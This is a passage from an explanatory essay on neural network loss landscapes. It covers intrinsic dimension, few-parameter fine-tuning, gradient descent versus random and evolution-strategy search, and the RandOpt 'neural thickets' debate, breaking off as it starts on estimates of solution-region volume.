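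For real networks, a quadratic approximation around one solution is evidently only a rough guide to the threshold. For a small image network with 19,466 parameters, the curvature around a trained solution implied a threshold of 431, but training needed 3,072 or 6,144 random directions, depending on how Cheng and colleagues generated them. For a smaller network with 6,634 parameters, the curvature implied 1,478 and training needed about 939. The two tests define success differently, so the numbers need not match. The threshold also depends on the direction from the start to the solution. In simulations, changing only that direction, while keeping curvature and distance fixed, changed the threshold by a factor of up to 37.

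A low threshold also doesn't mean guessing would work inside the subspace. If 114 numbers must each fall in a particular tenth of their range, a random draw succeeds on average once in 10^114 tries. The experiments succeed because an optimiser searches the subspace.

Well-chosen directions can reduce the number much further. Larsen and colleagues trained a network normally, took the main directions along which it had moved, and then retrained it from the start using only those. Between 20 and 60 directions were enough to reach full accuracy. We can infer little about codimension from this small number, because the directions came from a training run that had already reached a solution.

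### Why fine-tuning needs so few directions

Work on language models suggests that fine-tuning has very few constrained directions. *The Blessing of Dimensionality in LLM Fine-tuning* (Liang, Song and colleagues, 2026) studies evolution strategies, which train a model without computing gradients. Each step makes N copies of the model, adds random noise to all the weights of each copy, and scores the copies on the task. It then moves the original weights along a score-weighted average of the noise vectors. Classical theory suggests that N should grow with the number of parameters, but about 30 copies are enough for models with billions of parameters.

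They propose that only k directions determine whether a perturbation helps, and that k doesn't grow in proportion to model size. The components of Gaussian noise along k fixed directions have the same distribution in any number of dimensions, so the chance of an improvement depends on k and not on D. This is the argument behind the t^k rule, applied to improving a model instead of solving the whole task.

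To test the idea, they perturbed Qwen2.5 models with between 0.5 and 7 billion parameters and scored them on three sets of questions, on school mathematics, science and common sense. For each setting they drew 240 perturbations and calculated the expected gain from picking the best of N draws. The gain levelled off at around 30 to 40 draws for every model size. Some levelling off is expected as N grows, so the more informative finding is that larger models didn't need more draws to reach that point.

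This evidence is indirect. *Neural Thickets* (2026) cites Liang and colleagues as having shown that the curvature is low-dimensional, but their paper presents this as a hypothesis and doesn't measure the full range of curvatures. Evolution strategies can also succeed when few perturbations improve the model. In *The Evolution Strategies Paradox* (2026), Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues found cases where every perturbed copy scored worse than the original model, but the weighted average of the perturbations still improved it.

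The remaining directions are not completely free either. Liang and colleagues found that under constant noise, a model's score often rose, peaked and then fell. They reproduced this pattern in a quadratic model with 16 strongly curved directions and 112 weakly curved ones. Training quickly makes progress along the strong directions, while noise slowly builds up along the weak ones until its combined effect outweighs the gain. The number of constrained directions therefore depends on how large an effect must be to count.

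Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, went furthest in reducing the number of trained parameters. They started from low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a standard method that leaves the original weights fixed and trains small added matrices. Even its smallest setting trains about 2.5 million parameters on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, by the count in *How Low Can You Go* (2026). Their version, TinyLoRA, changes each weight matrix W to

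W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + … + v_uP_u)Vᵀ

The matrices U, Σ and V describe the directions in which W acts most strongly, and each P is a fixed random matrix. Training changes only the coefficients v. Many weight matrices can share the same coefficients, so the total number of trained coefficients can be as low as one.

Reinforcement learning with 13 trained parameters raised the model's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 76% to 91%. With 120 parameters, accuracy reached 95%. On harder problems, training so few parameters achieved less of the gain from full training. Across six mathematics benchmarks, training 13 parameters raised the average score from 40.3% to 50.1%, about two-thirds of the gain from training all 7.6 billion. In that comparison, the model scored 88.2% on GSM8K before this training, not 76%, so the size of the improvement on GSM8K depends partly on the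 test set-up.

The training objective mattered too. When Morris and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to reproduce worked solutions word by word, 13 parameters reached only 83% and 120 reached 84%. They suggest that supervised fine-tuning makes the model absorb many details irrelevant to the right answer, while reinforcement learning rewards only the answer. In geometric terms, reproducing a particular text imposes far more constraints than producing any text with the right answer.

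These 13 parameters don't measure intrinsic dimension in the earlier sense, because TinyLoRA takes its directions from the pretrained weights instead of drawing them uniformly at random. Morris and colleagues think the model may already have had the knowledge it needed and only had to change its style, for example by writing longer answers. They tested only mathematics. With so few trained parameters, Llama models improved much less than Qwen models, possibly because Qwen had seen similar problems in pretraining. Thirteen adjustments thus sufficed after pretraining had satisfied most of the constraints on a working language model, whereas training a randomly initialised network would have to satisfy all of them.

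## How can gradient descent reach regions that random guessing would never hit?

A wrong guess gives almost no information about where to look next. If a solution region has probability p under the initialisation distribution, guess and check takes 1/p draws on average, and the millionth draw is no more likely to succeed than the first. Gradient descent computes the slope of the loss at every step, and the slope can point towards a solution region that is still far away.

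### Three searches in a round bowl

The simplest case is a loss shaped like a round bowl:

L = ½(x₁² + x₂² + … + x_d²)

Suppose a search starts at a distance of 1 from the minimum and has to come within 0.1 of it. In d dimensions, a random guess within distance 1 of the minimum succeeds with probability 10^-d, because the target ball has a tenth of the radius of the ball being sampled.

The gradient of this loss at a point x is x itself, so a step of gradient descent with a learning rate of 1/2 halves the distance to the minimum. The distance goes from 1 to 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and then 0.0625, so four steps are enough in any number of dimensions.

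A third method uses only values of the loss. It picks a random direction, measures the loss at a few points along that line, and moves to the lowest point on the line. When the dimension d is high, a random direction is almost perpendicular to the direction of the minimum, so each step reduces the squared distance to the minimum by a fraction of only about 1/d on average. Reducing the distance tenfold means reducing its square a hundredfold, which takes about 4.6d steps.

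| Dimensions | Random guesses | Steps along random directions | Gradient steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10^10 | about 40 | 4 |
| 1,000 | 10^1000 | about 4,600 | 4 |
| 1,000,000 | 10^1,000,000 | about 4.6 million | 4 |

*How to Look Inside the Black Box* (Gasnikov, Gornov and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard result that a program can compute a function's whole gradient in at most a constant multiple of the time it needs for the function itself, however many parameters there are. Neural networks use backpropagation to do this. For a network with d parameters, the gradient therefore provides d numbers for a similar amount of work to computing the loss, which is a single number.

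### What it costs to do without the gradient

Methods that use only loss values can estimate the gradient from random directions. To do this at a point x, we draw a random Gaussian vector u, choose a small number μ, and compute

[L(x + μu) − L(x)]/μ × u

The fraction is approximately the slope along u. The estimate's average over many draws of u equals the gradient of a slightly smoothed version of the loss. But a single estimate is mostly noise because its squared length averages about d times that of the true gradient, so the search has to take much smaller steps or average many estimates.

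Gasnikov and colleagues recount that Yurii Nesterov and Vladimir Spokoiny analyzed this method in 2011. Their guarantee for smooth convex functions requires d times as many evaluations as gradient descent needs steps. (A function is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph, so any local minimum is a global one.) Duchi, Jordan and colleagues (2013), in *Optimal rates for zero-order convex optimization*, found the same factor when the loss values are noisy. With pairs of loss values, the error after a given number of steps was at most about √d times as large as with gradients. Because the error shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of steps, making up for a factor of √d takes d times as many steps.

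A better algorithm can't remove this penalty in general. *Lower Bounds For Gradient-Free Convex Optimization And Convex-Concave Saddle-Point Problems* (Dorn, Dvinskikh and colleagues, 2026) proves that on smooth convex functions, at moderate accuracy, every method that relies only on exact loss values needs about d times as many evaluations as the best gradient method needs steps. This holds even for methods that use randomness and have unlimited computing time between evaluations. The factor can fall to about √d if we know a limit on the sum of the absolute values of the minimum's coordinates.

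Gradient descent itself has guarantees that don't contain d. Chewi (2026), in *Lectures on Optimization*, proves that for a convex loss whose curvature is nowhere more than β, N steps with a learning rate of 1/β bring the loss to within

βR²/(2N)

of its minimum, where R is the distance from the starting point to the minimum. If β and R are both 1, then 100 steps guarantee a loss within 0.005 of the minimum, which is the loss at a distance of 0.1 in the round bowl. The bowl needed only four steps because it is much easier than the worst convex function.

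Dimension can still matter through β and R. A Gaussian initialisation lies about σ√d from the origin, so R may grow with the network. The number of steps also depends on the shape of the bowl. If the largest curvature is κ times the smallest, Chewi's bound for reducing the distance tenfold is about 4.6κ steps. That is 5 steps for a round bowl and 46,000 for one with 10,000 times more curvature along one axis than another. Descent can therefore be much slower in a long, narrow valley with two dimensions than in a bowl with a million dimensions and similar curvature along all of them.

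### A narrow hole in a flat plain

The losses of neural networks aren't convex, and without convexity the gradient can be useless. Suppose the parameter space is a d-dimensional cube with sides of length 1, and the loss is 0.05 everywhere except inside one small cube with sides of length 0.1, where it falls steadily to 0 at the centre. The gradient is zero outside the small cube, so gradient descent never moves if it starts there. The large cube has room for 10^d such small cubes, and measurements in one of them give no information about the others. Any search has to look through about half of them on average, or five billion in ten dimensions.

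Danilova, Dvurechensky and colleagues (2020), in *Recent Theoretical Advances in Non-Convex Optimization*, use this construction to show that a bound on the slope isn't enough to make a search practical. Chewi states the general result. If changing every coordinate by at most t changes the loss by at most Lt, the worst-case cost of getting within ε of the minimum is at least about

(L/2ε)^d

Here L is 1 and ε is 0.05, which gives 10^d. Versions of the theorem hold for methods that use gradients and for methods that use randomness.

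Smoothing the edges of the hole helps only a little. Arkadi Nemirovski and David Yudin, who developed this way of counting evaluations, considered functions whose first p derivatives all change at a limited rate. According to *Lower Bounds for Finding Stationary Points I* (2017), they proved that the worst-case number of evaluations still grows at least as fast as (1/ε)^(d/p), even if the search receives all p derivatives at every point.

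Chewi proves that even on non-convex functions, gradient descent reaches a point where the slope is less than s within 2βΔ/s² steps, where Δ is the difference between the starting loss and the lowest possible loss. This bound doesn't contain d either, so high dimension doesn't prevent gradient descent from going downhill. But the point it reaches may be a poor local minimum, or just part of the plain.

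One condition that rules out both plains and poor minima is the Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality. It requires the slope to be steep wherever the loss is high:

(length of the gradient)² ≥ 2α × (loss − lowest possible loss)

When this holds for some positive α, each step with a learning rate of 1/β removes at least a fraction α/β of the excess loss. The function doesn't have to be convex, and it can have many global minima. Chewi notes that some overparameterised models satisfy the condition.

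### Why the surroundings of a region matter more than its size

Gradient descent can easily find the hole in the plain if the plain slopes down toward it. Suppose the loss now rises gently from the edge of the hole to the walls of the large cube. If we set the loss threshold at the level of the hole's edge, the solution region is the same size as before, and a random guess still hits it with probability 10^-d. But gradient descent can now follow the slope to the hole from any starting point, so the hole's basin of attraction is the whole cube.

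Gradient descent ends in a solution region if it starts in that region's basin of attraction, so the probability of ending there depends on the region's size only through the size of the basin. A larger region can have a smaller basin. Suppose region A is a ball of radius 0.1 whose basin is a ball of radius 0.4, and region B is a ball of radius 0.2 surrounded by a flat plain, so its basin is no larger than B itself. In 100 dimensions, B has 2^100 (about 10^30) times the volume of A, so a successful random guess would almost certainly land in B. But A's basin has 2^100 times the volume of B's, so a successful run of gradient descent would almost certainly end in A.

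### Where the volume of a basin lies

We can't find the volume of a basin of attraction by measuring how far it extends around the solution, as the tentacles in Groisman's ring of oscillators show. Zhang and Strogatz (*Basins with Tentacles*, 2021) had already measured how much volume this misses in a sine-coupled version of the ring with 83 oscillators. This version has 41 stable patterns, which differ in how many full twists the phases make around the ring.

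Zhang and Strogatz moved the system away from each pattern in 1,000 random directions and measured how far it could go and still return. The distances were similar in all directions, which suggested that the basins were compact and rounded. They then calculated the total volume of cubes of that size around all the patterns. The cubes filled at most 10^-34 of the space, although the basins must fill essentially all of it.

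The rest of the volume was far from the pattern. When they started the system from millions of random points, those that led to a pattern were typically as far from it as two random points are from each other. Lines drawn outwards from a pattern left its basin and later re-entered it, often several times. Groisman proves formulas for the distances involved. In a ring of 10,000 oscillators, the largest ball around the untwisted pattern that fits inside its basin has a radius of 2.2. A line in a random direction first leaves the basin after about 50 units, and a typical point of the basin is about 180 units from the pattern.

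A counting argument makes such shapes likely in many other systems. If every basin fitted inside a cube half as wide as the whole space, it would take at least 2^n basins to fill an n-dimensional space. For n = 83 that is about 10^25, and the ring has only 41 basins. If the number of stable states grows more slowly than exponentially, the basins can't all fit inside smaller cubes. Long tentacles are one way for a basin to extend beyond such a cube, but Zhang and Strogatz note that a basin can also stretch continuously across the space, as it must when there is only one stable state.

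Some high-dimensional systems have basins without tentacles. *Rare but stable* (2026) describes a model of oscillators that also move through space, in which some rarely reached states have compact basins. The system recovers from small disturbances but never returns if pushed beyond a certain distance. The proposed explanation is that every oscillator in this model interacts with all the others. In a ring, oscillators affect only their neighbours, so distant configurations can settle through local rearrangements, which produce the tentacles.

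The counting argument is inconclusive for neural networks, because they may have exponentially many low-loss minima. Their solutions also tend to form large connected surfaces instead of isolated points. A basin around such a surface can reach most of the space without tentacles, because the surface itself may pass close to most starting points.

### Why wide networks have solutions near almost every starting point

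Early theorists considered local minima with high loss the main danger in training. In the mid-2010s, theorists argued from simplified models that most local minima of large networks have low loss, and that wider networks are more likely to start in a good basin when initialized randomly. These results are now mostly of historical interest. Work since 2018 has explained the success of very wide networks more directly. They have a solution so close to the starting point that the network behaves almost linearly on the way there.

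An example shows why width brings solutions closer. Suppose a network has 10,000 hidden units, each with a value of 1 or −1, and its output is the sum of each unit's value times its outgoing weight. If the outgoing weights start as random numbers of typical size 0.01, the output typically has a size of about 1, and the vector of outgoing weights has a length of about 1.

Suppose the output is 1 and the right answer is 0. Changing each of the 10,000 outgoing weights by 0.0001, up or down according to the sign of its hidden unit, corrects the output exactly. This moves the network a distance of √10,000 × 0.0001 = 0.01, or 1% of the length of the weight vector. With m hidden units, the distance is 1/√m, because each weight changes by only 1/m.

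Now suppose 100 training examples all have the right answer 0 and are different enough that their lists of hidden values are nearly perpendicular. The corrections then barely interfere with one another, and the total distance is about √100 × 0.01 = 0.1. Almost every random start is this close to a network that fits all 100 examples exactly.

But almost no random start is a solution. The chance that one random output is within 0.1 of the right answer is about 8%, so the chance that all 100 are is about 1 in 10^110. Guess and check would fail, even though nearly every guess is close to a solution. The nearest solution lies in one direction in a 10,000-dimensional space, and the gradient gives that direction. The squared error is nearly a round bowl in 100 directions and flat in the other 9,900. With a learning rate that halves the errors at each step, five steps would usually bring all 100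 outputs within 0.1 of the right answer.

Training also changes the hidden units' incoming weights, but in a very wide network each weight moves so little that the gradients of the outputs hardly change. This is called the neural tangent kernel regime, after the matrix of inner products between those gradients. As long as the gradients remain linearly independent, a large training error always produces a large slope, so the Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality holds along the training path. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues, 2025) summarises results showing that high-dimensional networks with standard scalings are approximately linear in their parameters, and that gradient descent converges to a global minimum.

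The explanation has limits. Very similar examples have nearly parallel gradients, so if two such examples have different right answers, the weights have to move much further to fit both. Practical networks also often change their hidden features substantially during training, which the linear approximation leaves out. Finally, the argument works just as well for random labels as for correct ones, so it explains low training loss but not good performance on new data.

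### Why evolution strategies work with 30 copies

Evolution strategies are random-direction methods, so in the worst case they should pay the full factor of d. Gasnikov and colleagues point out that this would be a factor of about a billion for a large language model. Yet about 30 copies per step are enough in fine-tuning. Dailey and colleagues explain this by separating each update into a useful part along the gradient and a random part at right angles to it. If we ignore errors in measuring the scores, the expected improvement from one update is roughly

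αG − α²T/(2N)

Here α is the step size, G is the length of the gradient of the score, N is the number of copies, and T is the curvature added up over all axes. The first term, which doesn't depend on N, is the benefit of moving a distance α along the gradient. The second is the harm from the random part, whose length is about α√(d/N). For a model with 7 billion parameters and 30 copies, the random part is about 15,000 times as long as the useful part. Such an update does little harm if most of the random movement is in directions that hardly affect the score.

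The same formula shows when the factor of d appears. With the best choice of α, the improvement is NG²/(2T), while a gradient step is guaranteed an improvement of at least G²/(2β), where β is the largest curvature. So when N is well below T/β, an update from N copies achieves a fraction Nβ/T of the gradient step's guaranteed improvement. In a round bowl with 7 billion dimensions, T is 7 billion times β, and 30 copies achieve about one part in 230 million. If the total curvature is only that of 100 equally curved directions, 30 copies achieve about 30%. For a given N, the fraction depends on the effective dimension, T/β, which seems to be small in fine-tuning.

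Dailey and colleagues tested this explanation by fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on small Sudoku puzzles. As the number of copies increased, the improvement per update rose and then levelled off, while the updates kept getting shorter. More copies mainly removed random movement that was already nearly harmless.

Training progress also depends on the size of the perturbations, measured by the standard deviation σ of the noise in each parameter. When σ was 0.001, the Sudoku model improved even though its perturbed copies scored worse than the original. At 0.0001 or 0.00025, more copies beat the original, but training made much less progress. The score is jagged at very small scales, which hides the differences between good and bad directions when the perturbations are too small. When they are too large, curvature distorts the comparison.

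Comparing copies works even when all of them are worse than the original, because they lie in a thin shell around it, at almost the same distance. Much of their drop in score is therefore shared, and subtracting the average score removes that shared part. The remaining differences depend partly on how well each copy's direction lines up with the gradient. Averaging also helps, since moving the model a short way towards only the best of the 30 copies improved it less than using the weighted average.

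### When evolution strategies approximate the gradient

A copy is about σ√d away from the original, and the average update reflects the slope over that whole distance. Sarkar and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, the average update approaches the local gradient as d grows if σ shrinks faster than 1/√d, so that the distance goes to zero. If σ shrinks in proportion to 1/√d, the average update can still depend on third and higher derivatives. If σ shrinks more slowly, the average update can grow without limit, even for some cubic functions.

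For 7 billion parameters, 1/√d is about 0.000012. The σ of 0.001 that worked for Dailey and colleagues is about 80 times larger and puts the copies about 84 units from the original. The theorem describes a trend as d grows and sets no exact limit for one model, but these experiments don't look much like the small-noise case. *EGGROLL, Unrolled* (Kaya and Hashemi, 2026) offers a possible reason why larger noise can still work. If the score is a quadratic function of the parameters, the average update equals the gradient at every noise scale, so σ can be large wherever the landscape is close to quadratic over the distance σ√d.

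These results concern the average over infinitely many copies. Kaya and Hashemi calculate that, for a locally linear score with d parameters, an estimate from N random directions has a squared error of about d/N times the squared length of the gradient. With 30 directions and billions of parameters, a single update is therefore almost perpendicular to the gradient, whatever the noise scale.

A small population of copies can sometimes train a network from a random start. Dailey and colleagues used 16 copies per step to train a 60,000-parameter image network to read handwritten digits. Language models seem to need far more. Sarkar and colleagues found that training even a small language model from scratch required large populations, and used up to 1,048,576 copies per step.

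## Does random guessing work once a model has been pretrained?

Random guessing can improve a large pretrained language model, but most of the gain comes from taking a vote among many guesses on each answer. Yulu Gan and Phillip Isola reported this in *Neural Thickets* in March 2026. They made small random changes to all of a model's weights and found that the changed models often did at least as well on a given task as the original. They concluded that a large pretrained model has a dense "thicket" of expert models around it. Other researchers have since reproduced the gains without changing any weights, which removes much of the evidence for that conclusion.

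### How common are improvements near the pretrained weights?

Gan and Isola define the solution density δ(m) as the chance that a random change to the weights raises the model's score on a task by at least m:

δ(m) = probability that s(θ + ε) ≥ s(θ) + m

Here θ is the list of pretrained weights, s is the score, and ε is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in each weight. The experiments used σ = 0.001 and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters.

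The density rose with model size at each of several margins. In samples of 500 changes per model, the share that matched or beat the original on GSM8K rose from 0% for the smallest model to 64% for the largest. On Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target, the share rose from 8% to 60%. Such high shares are plausible if only a few directions matter for a task, as the fine-tuning experiments suggest.

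The 64% is weaker evidence of improvement than it seems, because about half of the changed models would match or beat the original if random changes raised and lowered the score equally often. The density at a margin of five percentage points is better evidence, and it also rose with model size. But σ was the same for every model, so the noise may have been too strong for the small ones. Part of the trend could then reflect large models being more robust to noise, rather than having more experts nearby.

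Gan and Isola also tested whether the same changes help on every task. They ranked 500 changed models on each of seven tasks, including mathematics, programming and chemistry, and subtracted the average correlation between the rankings from 1. The result is 0 if the rankings are identical and 1 if they are unrelated. It rose with model size, and they concluded that the changed models are specialists that gain on some tasks and lose on others. But noise in the scores could also make the rankings unrelated. The models chose their words partly at random in these tests, so even an unchanged model would have scored differently from one run to the next.

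A much smaller experiment suggests that varied pretraining matters. Gan and Isola made 1,000 copies of a small network for continuing curves, each with different random changes to its weights. Without pretraining, none of the copies continued a test line well. After pretraining on lines, waves and other shapes, the copies produced many different continuations, and some were close to the right one. After pretraining on lines alone, the original network was already nearly perfect, so random changes did not help.

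### How RandOpt works

Gan and Isola turned random guessing into a training method called RandOpt:

1. Draw N random changes to the pretrained weights. The main experiments used 5,000, with σ between 0.001 and 0.003.
2. Score each changed model on 200 training examples.
3. Keep the K models with the best scores, usually 50.
4. Have all K models answer each test question, and return the most common answer.

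On Countdown, RandOpt raised the accuracy of the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model from 6.7% to 52.7%. PPO and GRPO, two standard reinforcement-learning methods, reached about 27% with the same training compute, but they gave only one answer per question, while RandOpt used 50. Gan and Isola also tested evolution strategies combined with a vote over 50 answers. With the same model, this combination scored higher than RandOpt on GSM8K (80.4% to 76.4%) but lower on Countdown (39.7% to 52.7%).

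The original code accidentally reused the same noise in weight matrices of the same shape, so the draws were not fully independent. This seems to have had little effect. In a check with 600 draws on a 3-billion-parameter model, accuracy was 55.6% with independent noise and 54.0% with the original code.

RandOpt fails without good pretraining. When it started from random weights, its accuracy on Countdown stayed near zero at every model size. RandOpt also didn't improve a version of GPT-2 with 0.1 billion parameters. The gains became large at around 1.5 billion parameters.

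Many of the gains also came from fixing the format of answers. Gan and Isola checked the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model's answers to 1,319 GSM8K problems. On 19.0% of them, the original model had found the right number but had not put it where the marking program looked for it, and RandOpt fixed the format. On another 12.3%, RandOpt corrected a wrong answer. Formatting therefore accounted for about three-fifths of the improvement. RandOpt got wrong only 0.7% of the problems that the original model had answered correctly.

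### What voting contributes

A vote among several models can be far more accurate than any one of them. Suppose each of 50 models has a 30% chance of answering a question correctly, and no single wrong answer has more than a 5% chance. The right answer then gets about 15 votes and each wrong answer gets at most two or three on average, so the vote is almost always right even though each model is usually wrong. The models have to make different mistakes for this to work, but none of them has to be better than the original model.

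*Consolidating Rewarded Perturbations for LLM Post-Training* (Zhang, Yang and Kasneci, 2026) compares RandOpt's 50-model vote with the single model that scored best on the training examples. The table gives test accuracy in per cent.

| Model and task | Original | Best single model | Vote of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, Countdown | 6.7 | 9.1 | 52.7 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, GSM8K | 58.8 | 59.1 | 76.4 |
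| Llama-3.1-8B, Countdown | 10.8 | 10.7 | 63.6 |
| OLMo-3-7B, Countdown | 64.8 | 74.4 | 85.0 |

In three of the four rows, the best of thousands of guesses was hardly better than the original model. Estimates of the single-model score vary. Cendra, Ezzerg and colleagues (2026) quote 67.9% for the GSM8K row in *Can Bayesian Optimization Efficiently Find a Strong Single Expert in Neural Thickets?* Even that is well below the vote's score.

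Changing the shape of the noise gives further evidence that the vote's success is a poor measure of solution density. *Modular Norm RandOpt* (Yoshihara and Hamade, 2026) adjusts the size of the noise to suit each part of the network. On GSM8K, its vote did better with 25 draws than RandOpt's did with 300, at least a twelvefold reduction in draws. High-scoring models were more common among its draws, but by the paper's calculation this would explain only a 1.2- to 1.8-fold reduction. Most of the improvement came from having enough correct voters on more of the questions. The advantage held even when all 25 draws voted, without selection. On Countdown, RandOpt's noise produced more high-scoring models, but its vote was less accurate.

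### The same gains with frozen weights

In *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (October 2026), Dufour, Gardès and colleagues tested whether RandOpt needs to change the weights at all. They left the weights alone and added a random number to the score that a language model gives each possible next token (a word or part of a word) before choosing one. Each "model" in the vote was the same network with its own list of random numbers, which stayed the same for every word it wrote and every question it answered. One list might slightly raise the score of "so" relative to "therefore", for example. Selection and voting worked as in RandOpt.

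With 1,000 draws and 50 voters, these output biases raised the accuracy of OLMo-3-7B-Instruct on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, from 63.3% to 81.3%. Random weight changes raised it to 74.7% with the same number of draws and to 80.7% with 5,000. Dufour and colleagues also ran a fuller comparison, using Gan and Isola's code and 5,000 draws for each method. They found no statistically clear difference on 22 of 28 combinations of model and task. The output biases did better on three and worse on three.

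Voting alone explains much of the gain in strong models. With no selection, a vote over 50 randomly sampled answers from the unchanged OLMo model scored 77.7% on MATH-500. Selection helped more when the original model was weak. For the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on Countdown, voting alone reached at most 34.3%, while both kinds of random change reached about 37.5%.

Weight changes and output biases may work equally well because a small weight change mostly acts by shifting the output scores. Dufour and colleagues predicted these shifts with a linear approximation and looked at the places where random noise had changed the model's preferred next token. The approximation predicted the new token correctly 89.7% of the time at σ = 0.001 but only 47.2% of the time at σ = 0.004, so the explanation covers only small changes. They also found that changing only one component of OLMo's first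 layer recovered at least 85% of the gain on Countdown.

RandOpt's success is therefore weak evidence for a neighbourhood full of experts, because the vote succeeds without one. A direct test of the selected models also casts doubt on the idea. On 200 new Countdown problems, the original OLMo model scored 67.7%, randomly changed models averaged 69.4%, and top-scoring changed models averaged 69.7%. The best one gained 11 points on the examples used to select it, but only 2.4 on the new problems.

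The solution-density measurements still hold because they score each changed model separately, without a vote. Dufour and colleagues tested nothing larger than 7 billion parameters, but the highest densities were at 32 billion, and their results do not rule out useful structure near the pretrained weights. Their results are also consistent with a high density at a margin of zero, since the average random change did no harm. An output bias is a parameter too, although these models lack one, so their method is also a random search close to the pretrained model. That search can succeed without changing the internal weights, where Gan and Isola located the experts.

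### Are there strong single experts nearby?

A search that learns from earlier guesses can find better single models than RandOpt, but strong ones seem to be rare. In August, Cendra and colleagues used Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the scores so far to choose the next point to test. They searched over combinations of 64 random directions in weight space and over the size of the change. In most settings, 200 guided trials found a single model at least as good as the best of RandOpt's 1,000 draws. The differences were often small. For the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on Countdown, the guided search averaged 19.7% and RandOpt 18.9%, while individual runs varied by several points.

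One of the ten guided runs on that model found a model with a test accuracy of 34.5%, compared with 15.5% for the original. Later runs never found it again, even when they searched the same 64 directions. The solution density at a margin of about 19 points is therefore probably above zero but very small, even if the density at a margin of zero is high. As the required improvement grows, the search becomes more like guess and check from scratch.

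Better search methods also made it easier to select models that scored well by chance. In one GSM8K run, the candidates' scores on the 200 selection examples rose from about 80% to 88% with no improvement on new problems. On MATH-500, the models chosen by Bayesian optimisation did slightly worse than the original model.

Combining many guesses works better than choosing one. Zhang and colleagues drew 500 random changes and averaged the best ones, giving more weight to changes that scored well and pointed in a shared direction. They kept the result only if it helped on separate examples, then searched again from the new point. Starting with the Qwen2.5 model in the first row of the table, they produced a single model that scored 26.2% on Countdown. So better single models can be reached from the pretrained weights without voting. But this method, like evolution strategies, compares many scores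 to choose a direction to move in, so its success is not evidence that a blind guess would find such a model.

### Which behaviours can chance find?

Solution density varies greatly from one behaviour to another, even around the same pretrained weights. In *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (November 2026) proposed an explanation. They adapted models to many tasks by adding one learned list of numbers, the same for every input, to the internal values at each layer. Across 18 models and 17 tasks, this "shift" reached an average accuracy of 74.6%, compared with 74.5% for LoRA and 62.0% for the original models. They argue that the pretrained model already has the ability and only needs the right shift. If so, a random change to the weights would produce an expert whenever it happened to cause roughly that shift.

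If so, random guessing should succeed more often when many different shifts work. Gröger and colleagues trained shifts for nine behaviours, such as answering in French, talking like a pirate and copying the input. To measure the region's width, they rescaled and rotated each shift and calculated the share of these variations that kept at least half of the effect. Separately, they made 300 random changes to each model's weights at each of several noise scales, kept the 20 best, and tested those on new examples. A changed model counted as an expert if it gained at least 10 percentage points and still wrote fluently.

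The search found an expert for 17% of the model–behaviour pairs with the widest quarter of regions, and for none of those with the narrowest quarter. In the eight models where it found any experts for these behaviours, width and success had a moderate correlation of 0.43. It never found an expert for French, pirate talk or a grumpy critic, the three behaviours with the narrowest regions. Trained shifts also produced the behaviours with wide regions most strongly, so width may not be the only cause.

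On GSM8K, an average of 20% of the 20 finalists were experts, compared with 1.3% for the nine behaviours. These percentages overstate how easy it is to guess an expert, because the finalists were the best of 300 draws. If 20% of the finalists are experts, that is four of the 300 draws, or just over 1%. The GSM8K percentage also varied widely between models. It was 87% for two Qwen models but at most 3% for ten of the 18 models.

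Some of these experts tended to solve the same new GSM8K problems as a model with a trained shift, with an overlap 1.36 times what chance would give. This is evidence that at least some random weight changes bring out a real ability, which the voting results alone could not show.

Gröger and colleagues measured these widths by shifting the model's internal values, so they are not volumes in weight space. They still show that one behaviour can be common near a pretrained model and another almost absent, even when training can produce both. The neighbourhood also changes during training. In OLMo-2-7B, the regions for ten behaviours filled about 17% of the test area after the main stage of pretraining, 40% in the finished base model and about 80% after instruction tuning.

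### Nearby volume and the whole space

Guess and check from a random start is hopeless even if solutions are very dense near the pretrained weights. For a model with 32 billion parameters, noise with σ = 0.001 covers a ball with a radius of about 179 (σ√D). If the initialisation has a standard deviation of 0.02, random starting points lie about 3,600 units from the origin. A ball with that larger radius is 20 times as wide, so the small ball's share of its volume is (1/20)^32,000,000,000, or about 1 in 10^41,600,000,000. If good models fill only 64% of the small ball, their share of the larger ball is lower by a factor of just 1.6.

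Solution density is the proportion of models in the small ball around the pretrained model that are good, while the chance of guessing a good model from scratch depends almost entirely on the ball's size. Good models elsewhere in the space would raise that chance, but sampling around one model doesn't detect them. It also can't show that pretraining ended in this region because the region is large, since a small region can also be full of good models.

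The density gives a rough lower limit on the region's size. If 64% of random changes leave the GSM8K score at least as high as before, models that do this well must fill about 64% of the ball. The region could be vastly larger than that, because it may extend much further than 179 units in directions that hardly affect the model's behaviour.

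## How is the volume around a trained network measured?

Random changes of a fixed size show what fraction of nearby networks still work, but not how far the region of working networks extends. To measure that distance, we can move away from the trained network in a straight line until the loss rises above the threshold, then repeat this in many random directions. Huang and colleagues estimated the volume from these distances. Their method is simple and fast, but Scherlis and Belrose showed that its estimates are usually too low by millions of orders of magnitude.

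### The ray method

In two dimensions, we can cut a solution region into thin slices that meet at the trained network, like slices of a pie. A slice of length r has the same area as an equally thin slice of a circle of radius r, so the area of the region is π times the average of r². In d dimensions, the same argument gives

V = ω_d × (average of r^d over all directions)

where ω_d is the volume of a ball of radius 1. Huang and colleagues estimated the average from 3,000 random directions per network.

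The formula counts only the points that a straight line from the trained network can reach without leaving the region. These points form what mathematicians call a star domain. For the network with output abx and a threshold of 0.01, the region is an endless strip along the curve ab = 1. Straight lines from the point (1, 1) reach only the part of the strip where a is between about 0.44 and 2.04.

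Fan and colleagues note that the method therefore always underestimates the volume of the true region. But they argue that a local measure may be more useful than a global one, because test error can vary widely across a connected low-loss region, so the total volume would include both networks that generalise and networks that don't.

### Why a typical estimate is far too low

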